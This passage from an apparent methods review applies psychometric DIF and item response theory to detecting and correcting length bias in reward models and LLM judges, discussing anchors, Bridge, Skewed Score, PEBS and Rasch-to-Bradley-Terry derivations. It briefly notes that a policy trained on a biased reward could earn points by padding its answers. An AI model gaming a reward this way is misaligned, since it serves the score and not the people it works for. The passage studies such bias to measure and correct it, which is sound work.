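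log odds of passing = ν_j + κ_j·x_i + (λ_j + ω_j·x_i)·η_i,

where x_i lists the response's features and η_i is its unobserved quality. The average of η_i can also depend on the features, which represents impact. κ_j represents uniform DIF and ω_j nonuniform DIF. One measurement could be the reward model's decision and the others judgements by several human raters. If the analyst sets κ and ω to zero for the raters, their judgements become the anchor, and the model can allow long responses to be truly better while estimating what the reward model adds for length itself.

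Ten features require twenty DIF terms for the reward model alone. Penalised methods limit these terms by adding a penalty for each one to the fitting criterion. A lasso penalty is proportional to the absolute size of each term and sets many small ones to exactly zero, while a ridge penalty is proportional to the square and only shrinks them. The lasso works best if few features matter, which is doubtful for reward models given how many different biases Fein and colleagues found. Both penalties also shrink the estimates of the remaining effects, so an analyst who wants to use them for a correction should refit the model without the penalty.

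Penalising differences between groups can't make up for a missing matching criterion. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (Padgett, 2026) tries to detect DIF in a single survey question about happiness, with no other questions to match on. The method estimates an average level and a sensitivity for each country and penalises differences between countries. Indonesia, Japan, Mexico and Turkey stood out over a wide range of penalty strengths. But Padgett accepts that Indonesians may be happier or may just tend to give higher answers, and that one question can't separate the two. Similarly, if the method had only reward scores to work with, it couldn't separate long responses being better from their just getting higher scores for their length.

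Testing many features also produces false flags. If none of 20 features has an effect and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each feature would need a p-value below 0.0025. This makes even one false flag unlikely but can hide real effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 times its rank divided by 20, and flags that feature and every feature ranked before it. On average, at most 5% of the flags will be false, provided the p-values are valid.

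That proviso matters because group differences in ability can distort the p-values. Kim's *Controlling Type I Error Rate in Evaluating Differential Item Functioning* lists the groups' average levels, sample size and test length among the factors that affect false-positive rates. The testing organisation ACT warns in *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* that when a test flags only about 5% of items, many of the flags may be errors, and that raising the threshold removes true flags as well as false ones. ACT's results support having people review flagged items.

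### After a flag

In school testing, reviewers usually try to find out why the groups differ. They may reword or remove a question if it depends on something irrelevant, or keep it if the second skill it measures belongs in the test. For example, the biology question about childhood diseases favours one sex among applicants with similar total scores, but a medical school may reasonably want applicants to know about these diseases.

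Reviewers could read long and short responses that have the same human rating but different results from the reward model. The long ones that pass might contain padding, or they might contain sound detail that a three-level rating was too coarse to capture. In the second case, the rating needs more work before anyone corrects the reward.

If a reward has several parts, such as the criteria in a rubric, a developer can drop or rewrite a biased one. An ordinary reward model is a single item, so removing it leaves no reward. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* suggests three other remedies for language-model judges: telling them to ignore length, calibrating their scores on a sample with human ratings, and controlling for length in later analyses. It advises repeating the reliability and bias checks after each remedy.

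A DIF flag does not provide a corrected reward. In the worked example, length raises the log odds of passing by 0.48, but subtracting 0.48 from each long response's score would generally be wrong. The reward model passes every response that beats the reference, rather than passing responses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the size of the shift in reward points depends on how widely the scores are spread. If the margins over the reference follow a logistic distribution within each stratum, 0.48 corresponds to about 0.27 standard deviations, which is 0.27 points if the standard deviation is 1 and 1.1 points if it is 4. The estimate is also an average over all long responses, so it may be too large for a response just over the length cut-off and too small for one of 900 words.

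To correct for the bias, the analyst has to model it in the reward scores. Psychometricians do something similar with partial invariance models, which hold the anchor items' parameters equal across groups, let the biased items' parameters differ, and estimate the groups' true difference. For a reward model, human ratings would be the anchor, and the reward score would have a separate intercept for long responses. Unlike an odds ratio, that intercept is in reward points, so the analyst could subtract it from the scores of long responses.

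Zheng (2026), in *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, tested partial invariance in a simulation. Each simulated survey had 1,000 respondents in two equal groups whose true average trait levels differed by 0.2. Four of the eight questions were unbiased. On the other four, Zheng shifted one group's thresholds, the trait levels at which a respondent moves to the next answer category, by up to 0.5. Zheng ran each condition 500 times. The partial invariance model came closest to the true gap in nearly all conditions. A plain average of question scores moved further from the true gap as the bias grew. A model that wrongly treated all eight questions as unbiased did adequately when the answers contained little noise, and worse when they contained more.

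The comparison with the plain average exaggerates the benefit, because Zheng calculated that average from the four biased questions only, while the partial invariance model also had the four unbiased ones. The model that treated all eight as unbiased is a fairer comparison. The simulation also used anchors that were unbiased by design, and Zheng specified them in the partial invariance model.

Zheng's analysis of four real surveys shows that anchors are harder to find in practice. The scale measures authoritarianism by asking which qualities matter most in children, such as obedience or self-reliance. For anchors, Zheng used questions on unrelated subjects, including optimism and enjoyment of complex thinking. In three of the four surveys, these anchors failed a test of equal thresholds between Black and White respondents. Zheng argues that anchors need only equal loadings, meaning that they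 track the trait equally strongly in both groups. But the paper also states that at least one question must have both equal loadings and equal thresholds to distinguish a true difference from bias. The bias also varied between surveys. In most, Black respondents chose the more authoritarian answers at a lower level of the trait than White respondents, but in one 2008 survey the pattern reversed on three of the four child-rearing questions.

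## How can we tell that two responses are equally good?

In the worked example, long responses had 62% higher odds of passing than short ones with the same human rating. This difference is evidence of bias only if responses with the same rating are equally good. If the raters undervalue detail, some of the advantage is deserved, and if they overvalue length, the true bias is larger than 62%.

School testers usually match students by their scores on the rest of the test. This method has its own weaknesses, and it isn't possible with a single reward score.

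### Matching on the rest of the test

A rest score is the total score without the question under study. Wallin and Huang (2026), in the review *Differential Item Functioning: Methodological Advances in Detection, Identification, and Interpretation*, point out that either score serves as an anchor. Leaving out the studied question does not remove bias in the other questions.

Purification is an attempt to remove biased questions from the matching score. The analyst tests every question for DIF, drops the flagged ones from the score, rematches the test takers and repeats the process until the set of flagged questions stops changing. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) warns that this can fail when several questions have DIF. Together they shift the matching score, which can hide their bias (masking) and make fair questions look biased (swamping). The flagged set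 may still stop changing, but as Wallin and Huang note, that doesn't prove the remaining questions are fair.

A short anchor of carefully chosen questions is less likely to include a biased one, but it links the groups imprecisely. A long anchor links them more precisely if all its questions are fair, but any biased ones distort the comparison.

Wallin and Huang illustrate the underlying problem with five questions, which could just as well be five criteria in a rubric. Suppose that, at equal quality, long responses have an advantage in log odds of

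0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8

on the five criteria. An analyst who wrongly picks the fifth criterion as the anchor sets its advantage to zero. The estimates then become

−0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0,

and the estimated average quality of long responses rises by 0.8. Three fair criteria now seem biased against long responses. Both versions predict exactly the same verdicts, so collecting more responses won't show which is right. In general, the analyst can add any constant c to the quality of every long response and subtract c from its advantage on every criterion without changing the fit.

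Some methods choose c automatically. One minimises the sum of the absolute advantages, which makes c the median of the five. In this example the median is 0, which is correct. But if a lenient judge gives long responses an advantage of 0.6 on three criteria and none on the other two, the median is 0.6. The method then treats the three biased criteria as fair and the two fair ones as biased, and it overestimates the quality of long responses by 0.6. Forcing the advantages to average zero instead would overestimate it by 0.36. These methods replace a chosen anchor with an assumption about how the bias is spread over the criteria, and the verdicts alone can't confirm that assumption.

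This is most worrying for length, since a judge that favors long responses probably scores them higher on most criteria. Ordinary confidence intervals don't reflect the problem, and they are generally unreliable when the analyst has used the same data to choose the anchor, even if the assumption behind the choice is correct.

### DIF is relative

Bechger and Maris (2014), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, argue that test results don't identify the difficulty of a question, only the difference in difficulty between two questions. They therefore define DIF for pairs. A pair has DIF if the difference in difficulty between its two questions varies between groups. Their test can show that the relative difficulty of two questions has changed, but not which question's difficulty changed. The undetermined constant C(x) puts a similar limit on reward scores.

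The choice of anchor can have large practical effects. *A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) describes a hypothetical test of three arithmetic questions, given to pupils at the end of primary school and the start of secondary school. The gap in difficulty between questions 2 and 3 is the same in both groups, but the gap between question 1 and the other two differs. One analyst uses questions 2 and 3 as the anchor because they are the largest set whose relative difficulty stays the same. Another uses question 1, a plain subtraction, because content experts say it is the only one that both groups should find easy. The two models fit the data equally well, but half of one group would reach the pass mark with the first anchor and only about 10% with the second.

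Real data can be just as ambiguous. Bechger and colleagues compared 424 twelve-year-olds who took 15 IQ-test questions on a computer with 572 who took them on paper. The questions looked the same in both versions, yet about 22% of the tests comparing pairs of questions were significant at the 5% level. The questions seemed to fall into three internally consistent clusters, and nothing in the data favoured one cluster as the anchor. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) analysed a 13-question exam in which one choice of anchor made almost all the other questions appear to differ between two groups of students.

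A claim that a reward model overrates long responses is therefore always relative to some other measurement, and with a single score there is none. Padgett had a similar problem when trying to test one survey question for DIF. The measurement model has four unknowns for each group: the average and spread of the trait, the strength of its link to the answer, and the amount of error. The answers to one question provide only an average and a spread. The penalty on group differences compensates for the missing information only by assuming that the groups are alike unless the data strongly suggest otherwise, and Padgett recommends using several questions whenever possible.

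### Human ratings, correct answers and experts

For an ordinary reward model, the anchor has to come from outside the model. Human ratings are the obvious choice because a reward model is meant to predict human preference, but they contain random error. In the simulated language-learning data of *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, one trained rater had a reliability of 0.69, where 1 is perfect, and the average of three had 0.87. Random error in the ratings, as in any matching score, makes length bias look too large if long responses are better on average. Averaging more raters reduces this error but doesn't remove a preference that all the raters share.

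The ratings must also cover everything the reward model is meant to measure. Suppose it should measure both accuracy and completeness, but the raters judge only accuracy. Among equally accurate responses, the long ones will often be more complete. An unbiased reward model would score them higher, so the analysis would show DIF. Wallin and Huang show that a school test question can likewise be fair given two abilities but appear biased when the analyst matches students on only one.

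Checking whether responses are verifiably correct avoids relying on raters' tastes. An analyst can compare a maths answer with the known solution, or run a program against tests. Fein and colleagues used correctness this way in their maths test. But correctness is usually graded only as pass or fail, so a clear proof and a barely readable one get the same grade. It also can be checked on only some prompts, and a reward model's length bias on those may not predict its bias elsewhere. Singhal and colleagues, for example, found that length accounted for much less of the gain in reward on technical questions than on WebGPT.

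Expert panels can judge open-ended responses and notice errors that ordinary raters miss, such as the invented "autumn hormone" in the long answer about leaves. But panels are expensive, and experts can also favor thorough responses, so they are probably most useful as a check on cheaper ratings. If ordinary raters agree with experts on short responses but score long ones higher than experts do, the analyst has found a bias in the proposed anchor before using it.

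### The precedent of essay scoring

Testing companies have used computers to mark essays for decades, using human marks as the standard. Critics have long complained that these programs reward length. The usual defence is that better writers tend to write more in a timed exam and that human examiners also give longer essays higher marks. Both sides can be right, because a program can reward length for the same reasons as human examiners and still reward it too much.

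Ratings can pass standard agreement checks and still have a length bias. In 2012, Williamson and colleagues published benchmarks that require, among other things, a correlation of at least 0.70 with human marks and an average within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* applies these benchmarks to simulated ratings with a built-in length bias. The simulation covers three language models, each using four versions of the instructions. The combined rating had a correlation of 0.88 with the average human rating, and the two averages differed by 0.01 standard deviations. It also met the benchmark for agreement with individual raters.

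The averages matched because the language models scored long responses higher than the human raters did and short ones lower, and these errors cancelled. Consistency checks also failed to find the bias, because a preference for length shared by all three models makes their scores more consistent, and the analysis counts that consistency as signal. The analysis attributed a variance of 1.09 to real differences between responses for the models and 0.87 for the human raters, and the models' figure was higher partly because of length. Adding more models with the same preference would make the ratings look more reliable without making them less biased.

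Directly comparing machine and human ratings at different lengths was the check that worked. Essay scorers can similarly check whether the gap between machine and human marks is larger for one group of students than for another.

### Bridge: do judges favour brevity?

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison of this kind for language models. Its method, Bridge, was designed for language models that act as judges, but its extension for continuous scores would suit a reward model.

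Bridge starts from an unobserved human preference score Z_h for each response, or for each pair of responses. Human ratings follow an ordered logistic model, in which a higher Z_h makes higher ratings more likely and a set of cut-offs separates the rating categories. The judge has its own cut-offs and its own score:

Z_judge = β·Z_h + γ·X.

X lists features such as length and bold text. The judge gives more weight to a feature than people do if its γ is positive, and less if it is negative.

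Fitting the model takes three steps:

1. Find the probability that the judge gives each possible rating, either from the model's output probabilities or by sampling many judgments.
2. Convert those probabilities into Z_judge. With only two possible ratings, this is just the log odds.
3. Rearrange the equation to Z_h = (Z_judge − γ·X)/β and estimate β, γ and the human cut-offs by predicting the human ratings from Z_judge and X.

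Maia Polo and colleagues applied this to six judges and two datasets. BigGen Bench has human ratings on a five-level scale for 2,780 responses to 695 prompts. They also took 5,000 single-turn queries from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous models. They began with 47 features, merged the highly correlated ones, and corrected for multiple testing. The table gives γ for one standard deviation of each feature. In Chatbot Arena, the features are differences between the two responses.

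| Judge | Length, BigGen Bench | Length, Arena | Creativity and engagement, Arena | Bold text, Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.39 | −0.54 | −0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −0.83 | −2.05 | −1.27 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.43 | −1.02 | −0.64 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.78 | −1.61 | −1.10 | 0.77 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −0.44 | −1.17 | −0.78 | 0.66 |
| Prometheus-v2 | −0.74 | −1.20 | −0.77 | 0.62 |

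These estimates are all significant at the 5% level and suggest that the judges favour bold text more than Arena users do, but favour length less than people do on both datasets. The length result contradicts the usual view that judges favour length more than people do, which also underlies length-controlled AlpacaEval, a benchmark that adjusts a judge's preferences for length. Maia Polo and colleagues also found a negative length estimate for GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's main judge. They think the results probably differ because they analysed individual responses, while the AlpacaEval work compared whole systems.

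They also split the Arena queries into technical and non-technical ones. The differences on technical queries were not significant after correction, which they take as a hint that judges and people differ mainly on subjective questions. The length estimates don't support this. GPT-4.1's length coefficient was −0.60 on technical queries and −0.55 on the others, so the smaller sample better explains the lack of significance.

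### Could noise in the judge explain the sign?

An ordinary DIF analysis matches responses on the human rating and tests whether the judge's score depends on length. Step 3 of Bridge instead holds the judge's score fixed and tests whether length helps to predict the human rating. The two approaches would agree if the equation for Z_judge were exact, but real judges make mistakes about quality that no listed feature explains, and the equation has no term for these mistakes.

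Suppose that a judge has no preference about length but makes random mistakes, and that long responses are better on average. If the judge gives a long and a short response the same score, it has more likely underrated the long one, which comes from a better group, so people will tend to prefer the long one. Length therefore helps to predict the human rating even after accounting for the judge's score. Bridge reports this as a negative γ, as if the judge favoured short responses.

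A simple linear version shows how large the error can be. Let quality q and length ℓ both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and let the judge's score be q + bℓ + e, where b is its true preference for length and e is random error with variance s². Regressing quality on the judge's score and length, and rearranging as Bridge does, gives

b − ρs² / (1 − ρ²)

instead of b. With b = 0.1, ρ = 0.4 and s² = 0.5, the result is −0.14. A judge that favours long responses appears to favour short ones, although its score has a correlation of 0.82 with quality. Sampling the judge 50 times per response, as Maia Polo and colleagues did for the three open models, removes only the errors that vary from one sample to the next. It doesn't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time.

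Their appendix on misspecification doesn't test this. In its simulation, they add a squared term to the judge's score and find that the estimates of γ stay fairly accurate unless the distortion is extreme. But the simulated judge has no random error, and the features are independent of the human score, so ρ is zero and, by the formula, noise would do no harm anyway. In another experiment, they use GPT-4o-mini as both the simulated human and the judge, and subtract a formatting feature from the judge's score. The estimate of γ correctly moves by exactly −1, but this judge also has almost no error relative to the "human".

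Some results on real data fit the noise explanation. On BigGen Bench, the coefficient for writing quality is negative for all six judges and significantly so for three. These judges probably don't undervalue clear, coherent writing, but noise produces a negative coefficient for any feature that is more common in better responses. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano also has larger negative length coefficients than GPT-4.1, as one would expect if it makes more mistakes. This comparison is rough because each judge's coefficients are on a different scale, and GPT-4.1-nano's are also larger for bold text.

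Noise is a less likely explanation for the preference for bold text, because it would produce a positive coefficient only if responses with more bold text were worse once the other features were held fixed. Some judges may well favour brevity, just as the newer reward models tested by Fein and colleagues penalised wordy solutions, but Bridge's estimates can't establish this.

None of this matters much if the aim is to predict human ratings. With 20 to 320 human labels, Bridge improved on the judges' raw probabilities, and most of the gain came from recalibrating the scores without using any features. But a prediction is risky to use as a reward. If long responses were better in the data, the best prediction adds points for length to make up for the judge's mistakes, and a policy trained on it could earn those points by padding its answers.

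### Treating human and machine graders alike

If we condition on either score, errors in that score distort the estimate. Two other approaches treat the human and the machine as graders of the same responses.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, put both kinds of grader into one Bayesian regression. For choices between two responses, their model is

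log odds of choosing the first = β0 + β_pair + β_grader + λ_grader · (length difference).

β_pair depends on which two language models wrote the responses, and β_grader is the grader's general tendency to choose the first response. Each grader, human or machine, has its own length slope λ. The slopes come from a shared distribution, which steadies the estimates for graders with few decisions. The output is a range of plausible values for each slope.

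All the data in *Skewed Score* are simulated. In the length example, the machine grader's slope for length is clearly positive, and Dubois and colleagues infer that it prefers longer outputs regardless of quality. The slope can't establish this, because the statistical model accounts for the average quality of each language model but not for the quality of each response. The slope therefore also includes any tendency for longer responses to be better. The gap between the machine's slope and the human's is more informative because both graders score the same responses. But this gap can also mislead, because an inconsistent grader's scores are less strongly related to every feature of a response, including the quality that comes with length.

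The regression in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* subtracts the human rating from the machine's rating, then estimates how the difference varies with length. Random errors in either rating make this estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as they are unrelated to length. This makes it the safest of these analyses against noise. However, both ratings must be on the same scale. If the machine spreads good and bad responses further apart than people do, its ratings will exceed theirs on good responses, and if those are often long, the excess will look like an effect of length. The simulated graders share a scale from 0 to 5, but reward scores have no such scale, so a developer would first have to convert them into rating points.

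### What if the raters favour length?

All these comparisons use people as the standard, and people may overvalue length themselves. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that annotators often have no settled opinion and make one up when asked, so the wording or order of the options can affect the answer. When they removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

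Those figures concern harm, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that clear differences in quality are probably easier to judge. Another of their points is more relevant to length. Annotators can take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical, and one who takes it to mean informative may choose the longer response every time. That annotator would answer the same way if asked again, so repeating questions can't reveal the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest DIF analysis of the annotators instead, to check whether different groups use the same word for different qualities.

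Maia Polo and colleagues reply to the general objection by arguing that corrections should be relative to human preferences if the goal is agreement with humans, because removing a feature that both people and judges value could make the judge agree with people less. This is a good reply for a reward model whose stated purpose is to predict human preference. It also allows a substantial correction where training has exaggerated the raters' preference for length, as it did on WebGPT. Returning that reward model to the raters' mild preference would remove much of its length effect, whether or not the preference is justified.

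The reply is weaker if people would reject the preference on reflection, or if training extends it beyond the range of lengths they rated. For example, that raters like one extra paragraph doesn't mean they would like five. A developer can test the raters by showing them pairs in which the longer version adds words but no information, like those used to test language-model judges in *Judging the Judges*. If the raters still choose the padded version, their ratings are a poor anchor for length, and the developer needs correct answers or experts with explicit instructions about padding.

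## What does item response theory add?

The DIF tests described so far match responses on an observed rating and treat that rating as the response's true quality. Item response theory (IRT) treats quality as an unknown number and estimates it from all of a response's ratings, allowing for strict raters and hard criteria. This is useful when ratings are noisy or when different people rated different responses, but IRT still needs an anchor.

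### The Rasch, two-parameter and many-facet models

In the Rasch model, the probability that response n meets criterion i of a rubric is

P(pass) = σ(θ_n − b_i),

where θ_n is the quality of the response, b_i is the difficulty of the criterion and σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model. Both quantities are in logits, the units of log odds. A response with a quality of 1 has a 73% chance of meeting a criterion of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance of meeting one of difficulty 1.

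The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a_i for each criterion:

P(pass) = σ(a_i(θ_n − b_i)).

If a_i is 2, the 73% chance becomes 88%, and a response with a quality of −1 has a 12% chance instead of 27%. The criterion therefore separates good responses from bad ones more sharply.

Under the Rasch model, two responses that each meet three of the same five criteria get the same estimated quality, whichever three they meet. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, lists this property, the sufficiency of sum scores, among the reasons the Rasch model has special status. The two-parameter model gives more weight to criteria with high discrimination. This can be a problem if length affects many criteria, because the model may give the most weight to those that track length best.

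The many-facet Rasch model adds raters and allows graded ratings:

log [P(rating k) / P(rating k − 1)] = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k.

Here δ_i is the difficulty of the criterion, α_j is the severity of rater j and τ_k is the threshold for moving up to category k. A rater who is one logit more severe has 0.37 times the odds of giving the higher of two adjacent ratings.

Raters can differ greatly in severity yet correlate about equally well with human marks. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark 977 Portuguese essays on a 1,000-point scale. The models' average marks ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it, but their correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Like C(x), constant severity doesn't affect best-of-n selection. Severity that varies with length is harmful, and the basic model leaves it out. *Dynamic Extended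 Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) makes the general point that constant severity may be unrealistic when raters have differential biases.

If there is only one criterion, such as overall quality, the many-facet model reduces to one in which each rater is an item. *VetScore* (2026) uses this version to model annotators' ratings of how harmful veterinary claims could be. For an ordinary reward model, the human raters and the reward model would each be an item, and length bias would be DIF on the reward model item.

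### From Rasch to Bradley-Terry

Suppose one rater judges responses A and B on a pass-or-fail criterion, and let d be the criterion's difficulty plus the rater's severity. If the two judgments are independent once quality is known, then

P(only A passes) = e^(θ_A − d) / [(1 + e^(θ_A − d))(1 + e^(θ_B − d))]

P(only B passes) = e^(θ_B − d) / [(1 + e^(θ_A − d))(1 + e^(θ_B − d))].

If exactly one response passes, the probability that it is A is the first expression divided by the sum of the two. The denominators cancel, and so does e^(−d), which leaves

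e^(θ_A) / (e^(θ_A) + e^(θ_B)) = σ(θ_A − θ_B).

This is the Bradley-Terry model. In the earlier example about the South African president, the responses scored 1.2 and 0.4. If those scores are their qualities, the responses pass 77% and 60% of the time with d = 0, and 55% and 35% with d = 1. In both cases, if only one passes, there is a 69% chance that it is A.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) credits this derivation to the psychometrician David Andrich and adds a shorter one. In the shorter one, response B is itself the test that response A has to pass, with difficulty θ_B, so the Rasch formula gives σ(θ_A − θ_B) directly. The same idea underlies the DIF tests, where a response passed if it beat a fixed reference.

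Severity cancels in a comparison for the same reason as the arbitrary constant C(x), but a preference for length does not. If a rater adds γ logits for each unit of length ℓ, the probability becomes

σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ(ℓ_A − ℓ_B)).

A reward model trained on that rater's choices can fit them perfectly by learning θ + γℓ. Switching from ratings to comparisons therefore removes differences in severity from the training data, but not length bias.

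### IRT tests of DIF

The likelihood-ratio test fits an IRT model twice. The first fit gives the studied item the same parameters for long and short responses, and the second lets them differ. Both fits hold the anchor items equal across the groups and allow long responses to have a different average quality. The test statistic is

G² = 2(log-likelihood of the free model − log-likelihood of the equal model).

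If the log-likelihoods are −2407.1 and −2410.3, G² is 6.4. Under the Rasch model only the difficulty can differ between groups, so the 5% threshold is 3.84. G² exceeds it, so the item has significant DIF. The two-parameter model also lets the discrimination differ, which raises the threshold to 5.99. A difference in difficulty alone is uniform DIF, and a difference in discrimination is nonuniform DIF.

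Lord's chi-square test compares separate estimates for the two groups. If v holds an item's discrimination and difficulty, and Σ is the matrix of their sampling variances and covariances, the statistic is

χ² = (v_long − v_short)ᵀ (Σ_long + Σ_short)⁻¹ (v_long − v_short).

When only difficulty is compared, χ² is the squared difference between the two difficulty estimates divided by the sum of their squared standard errors. If a criterion's difficulty is 0.2 for long responses and 0.7 for short ones, each with a standard error of 0.15, χ² is 0.25/0.045, or 5.6. Before computing χ², the analyst must use anchor items to put both sets of estimates on one scale, because each separate fit has its own zero point. An error in this scaling shifts every difficulty and can create false DIF.

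A length term avoids splitting the responses into two groups. For a single quality rating, the model is

log [P(rating k) / P(rating k − 1)] = θ_n − α_j − τ_k + γ_j·ℓ_n.

γ_j is the length-by-rater interaction. It measures how much rater j's log odds of giving the higher rating rise with each unit of length when quality stays the same. If the analyst sets γ to zero for the human raters, a positive γ for the reward model means that it rewards length more than they do. A likelihood-ratio test compares this model with one in which the reward model's γ is also zero.

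Reward scores are continuous, so the reward model needs its own equation:

r = C(x) + a·θ_n + γ·ℓ_n + error.

Here γ is measured in reward points. Human ratings can keep their ordered categories, and both equations use the same θ_n. Unlike simple matching, estimating quality and length bias together accounts for random error in the human ratings.

### "Rating the Raters"

Sachdeva and Boudol published the closest worked example in August 2026. Their study concerns hate speech ratings and does not test length.

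Sachdeva and Boudol started from 50,070 social-media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from the comment's sentiment to whether it called for genocide. A many-facet Rasch model of the human ratings gave each comment a hatefulness score and each question a difficulty. Nine language models then answered the questions for two subsets of the comments, one of 70 with more than 200 human annotations each and one of 5,990 with at least four human raters each. They fixed the scores and difficulties at the values estimated from the human ratings and estimated each language model's severity on that scale.

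All nine severities were below the human median, so the models rated comments as hateful more readily. The severities ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. At −1.27, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent categories are 3.6 times those of a rater at zero. In a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to have higher severities (a correlation of 0.52).

Severity also depended on the question, with 30 of the 90 model-question terms significant. All nine models applied the overall hate speech label more readily than their severities predicted, but they were generally stricter about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, most models became stricter, though the effect was significant only for the four least capable models. The reported odds ratios ranged from 1.31 to 1.84. A model's severity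 estimate therefore depends partly on the prompt.

The terms for target groups come closest to a length test, and 82 of the 126 were significant. The study's charts mark any result that reaches the 10% level as significant. If the counts include all of these results, chance alone would produce about 9 significant question terms and 13 significant target-group terms, far fewer than the study found.

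Sachdeva and Boudol treated each human-based score as exact, although some comments had only four raters. Error in these scores can exaggerate length bias, just as it does when matching on ratings. A length study should instead estimate quality along with the bias and let average quality vary with length.

### Consistent judges and individual rating scales

A judge can be consistent and still favour length. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested the consistency of seven language-model judges using versions of the judging prompt as items. The versions were the original and three variants with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. Their graded response model extends the two-parameter model to ordered ratings:

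P(rating of k or higher) = σ(a_p(θ_n − b_pk)).

Each prompt version p has its own discrimination and thresholds, but all versions share one quality θ_n per response.

One study measured the consistency of model judges in two ways. The first is how much the spread of estimated quality within a rating category varies between versions of the prompt, which should be below 0.1. The second is marginal reliability, the share of variance in estimated quality that does not come from estimation error, which should be above 0.7. GPT-4o met both thresholds when judging the relevance of summaries, with 0.05 and 0.92. No judge met both on every criterion, and all seven had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 when judging whether dialogue was understandable. More detailed instructions generally made judges less sensitive to the prompt's wording but had little effect on reliability.

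A judge that favours long answers will probably do so under all four versions, so neither measure would reveal the preference. Choi and colleagues also compare judges with people, but one of their two measures is the distance between the overall distributions of estimated quality. A judge could match the human distribution exactly and still rank the responses differently. Their framework does not model verbosity bias, and they suggest using DIF to model it in future work.

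Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models differences between human raters instead. Each rater gets a slope and an offset for converting reward scores into ratings:

rating = slope_j · r + offset_j + error.

Most raters provide too few ratings to estimate these well, so PEBS pulls each estimate toward the average:

adjusted slope = ω_j · (rater's own slope) + (1 − ω_j) · (average slope), with ω_j = T / (T + V_j).

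T is the variance of true slopes between raters, and V_j is the sampling variance of rater j's estimated slope. If a rater's estimated slope is 12, the average is 8 and V_j equals T, the adjusted slope is 10. If V_j is three times T, the adjusted slope is 9. The same adjustment applies to the offsets.

Raj tested this on 1,394 raters from PRISM, who scored responses from 0 to 100. The root mean squared error fell from 25.52 with a single conversion for all raters to 23.33 with PEBS, a reduction of 8.58%. Most of the gain came from the offsets, which reduced the error by 7.46% on their own, compared with 0.74% for slopes alone. PEBS needed about five ratings per rater to beat the single conversion.

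PEBS left the share of correctly ranked pairs at 68.34%. Its adjustment is an increasing linear function, which preserves the order of scores, so a padded answer that won before the adjustment still wins after it. Raj also reports a reinforcement learning test in which the uncorrected reward collapsed and the PEBS version did not. Rescaling a reward has the same effect as changing the weight of the KL penalty, which could explain part of that result.

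The method did not help in every case. On HelpSteer2, where Raj grouped ratings by prompt rather than by rater, four attributes improved but verbosity showed no clear gain. Among reward models trained on coherence ratings, the method made coherence predictions 171% worse for the one built on Llama-3-8B and 110% worse for the one built on Yi-1.5-34B.

To address length, PEBS would need a length slope for each rater, which it could pull toward the average in the same way. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) also uses IRT to correct human labels. With a length slope, such methods could correct for raters whose preference for length is unusually strong or weak, but the average rater's preference would remain in the reward.

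### What several criteria make possible

An analyst who has scores on several rubric criteria, rather than a single reward score, can test some criteria against the others. An IRT model can then correct for a biased criterion without discarding it.

Suppose a rubric has five criteria of difficulty 0 and a long response meets three of them. Its estimated quality under the Rasch model is ln(3/2), or 0.41. Now suppose a DIF test has found that two of the criteria are 0.8 logits easier for long responses. The analyst gives those two a difficulty of −0.8 for long responses and keeps the other three at 0. The estimate falls to 0.10, the value of θ that solves

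3σ(θ) + 2σ(θ + 0.8) = 3.

The correction of 0.3 logits requires no human ratings, but it does require the other three criteria to be fair.

IRT also provides a standard error, which is about 0.9 logits here. Five criteria are therefore too few to measure a single response precisely, and the correction is much smaller than this error. The correction still matters because random errors average out over many responses, while a length bonus always pushes training in the same direction. A response that meets every criterion has no finite estimate unless the analyst adds a prior, which is an assumption about how quality is distributed.

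### Do the assumptions hold?

These models assume that one quality explains all the ratings. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) tests this assumption with the usual checks on 6,245 people's answers to 14 questions about computer and mobile-device tasks. In each of its two subscales, one dominant factor explained at least 80% of the variance. The residuals, the differences between actual and predicted answers, still contained some structure, which separated questions about setting up devices from those about malware scanning and document writing. The adjusted Q3 statistic, a correlation between two questions' residuals, exceeded the 0.20 guideline for two pairs of questions. Dropping one question from each pair did not change the main comparisons, so the study kept a single dimension for each subscale.

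The same checks on a rubric could reveal a length effect limited to a few criteria, because those criteria would have correlated residuals. A length effect on every criterion would instead strengthen the dominant factor and make the rubric look more one-dimensional.

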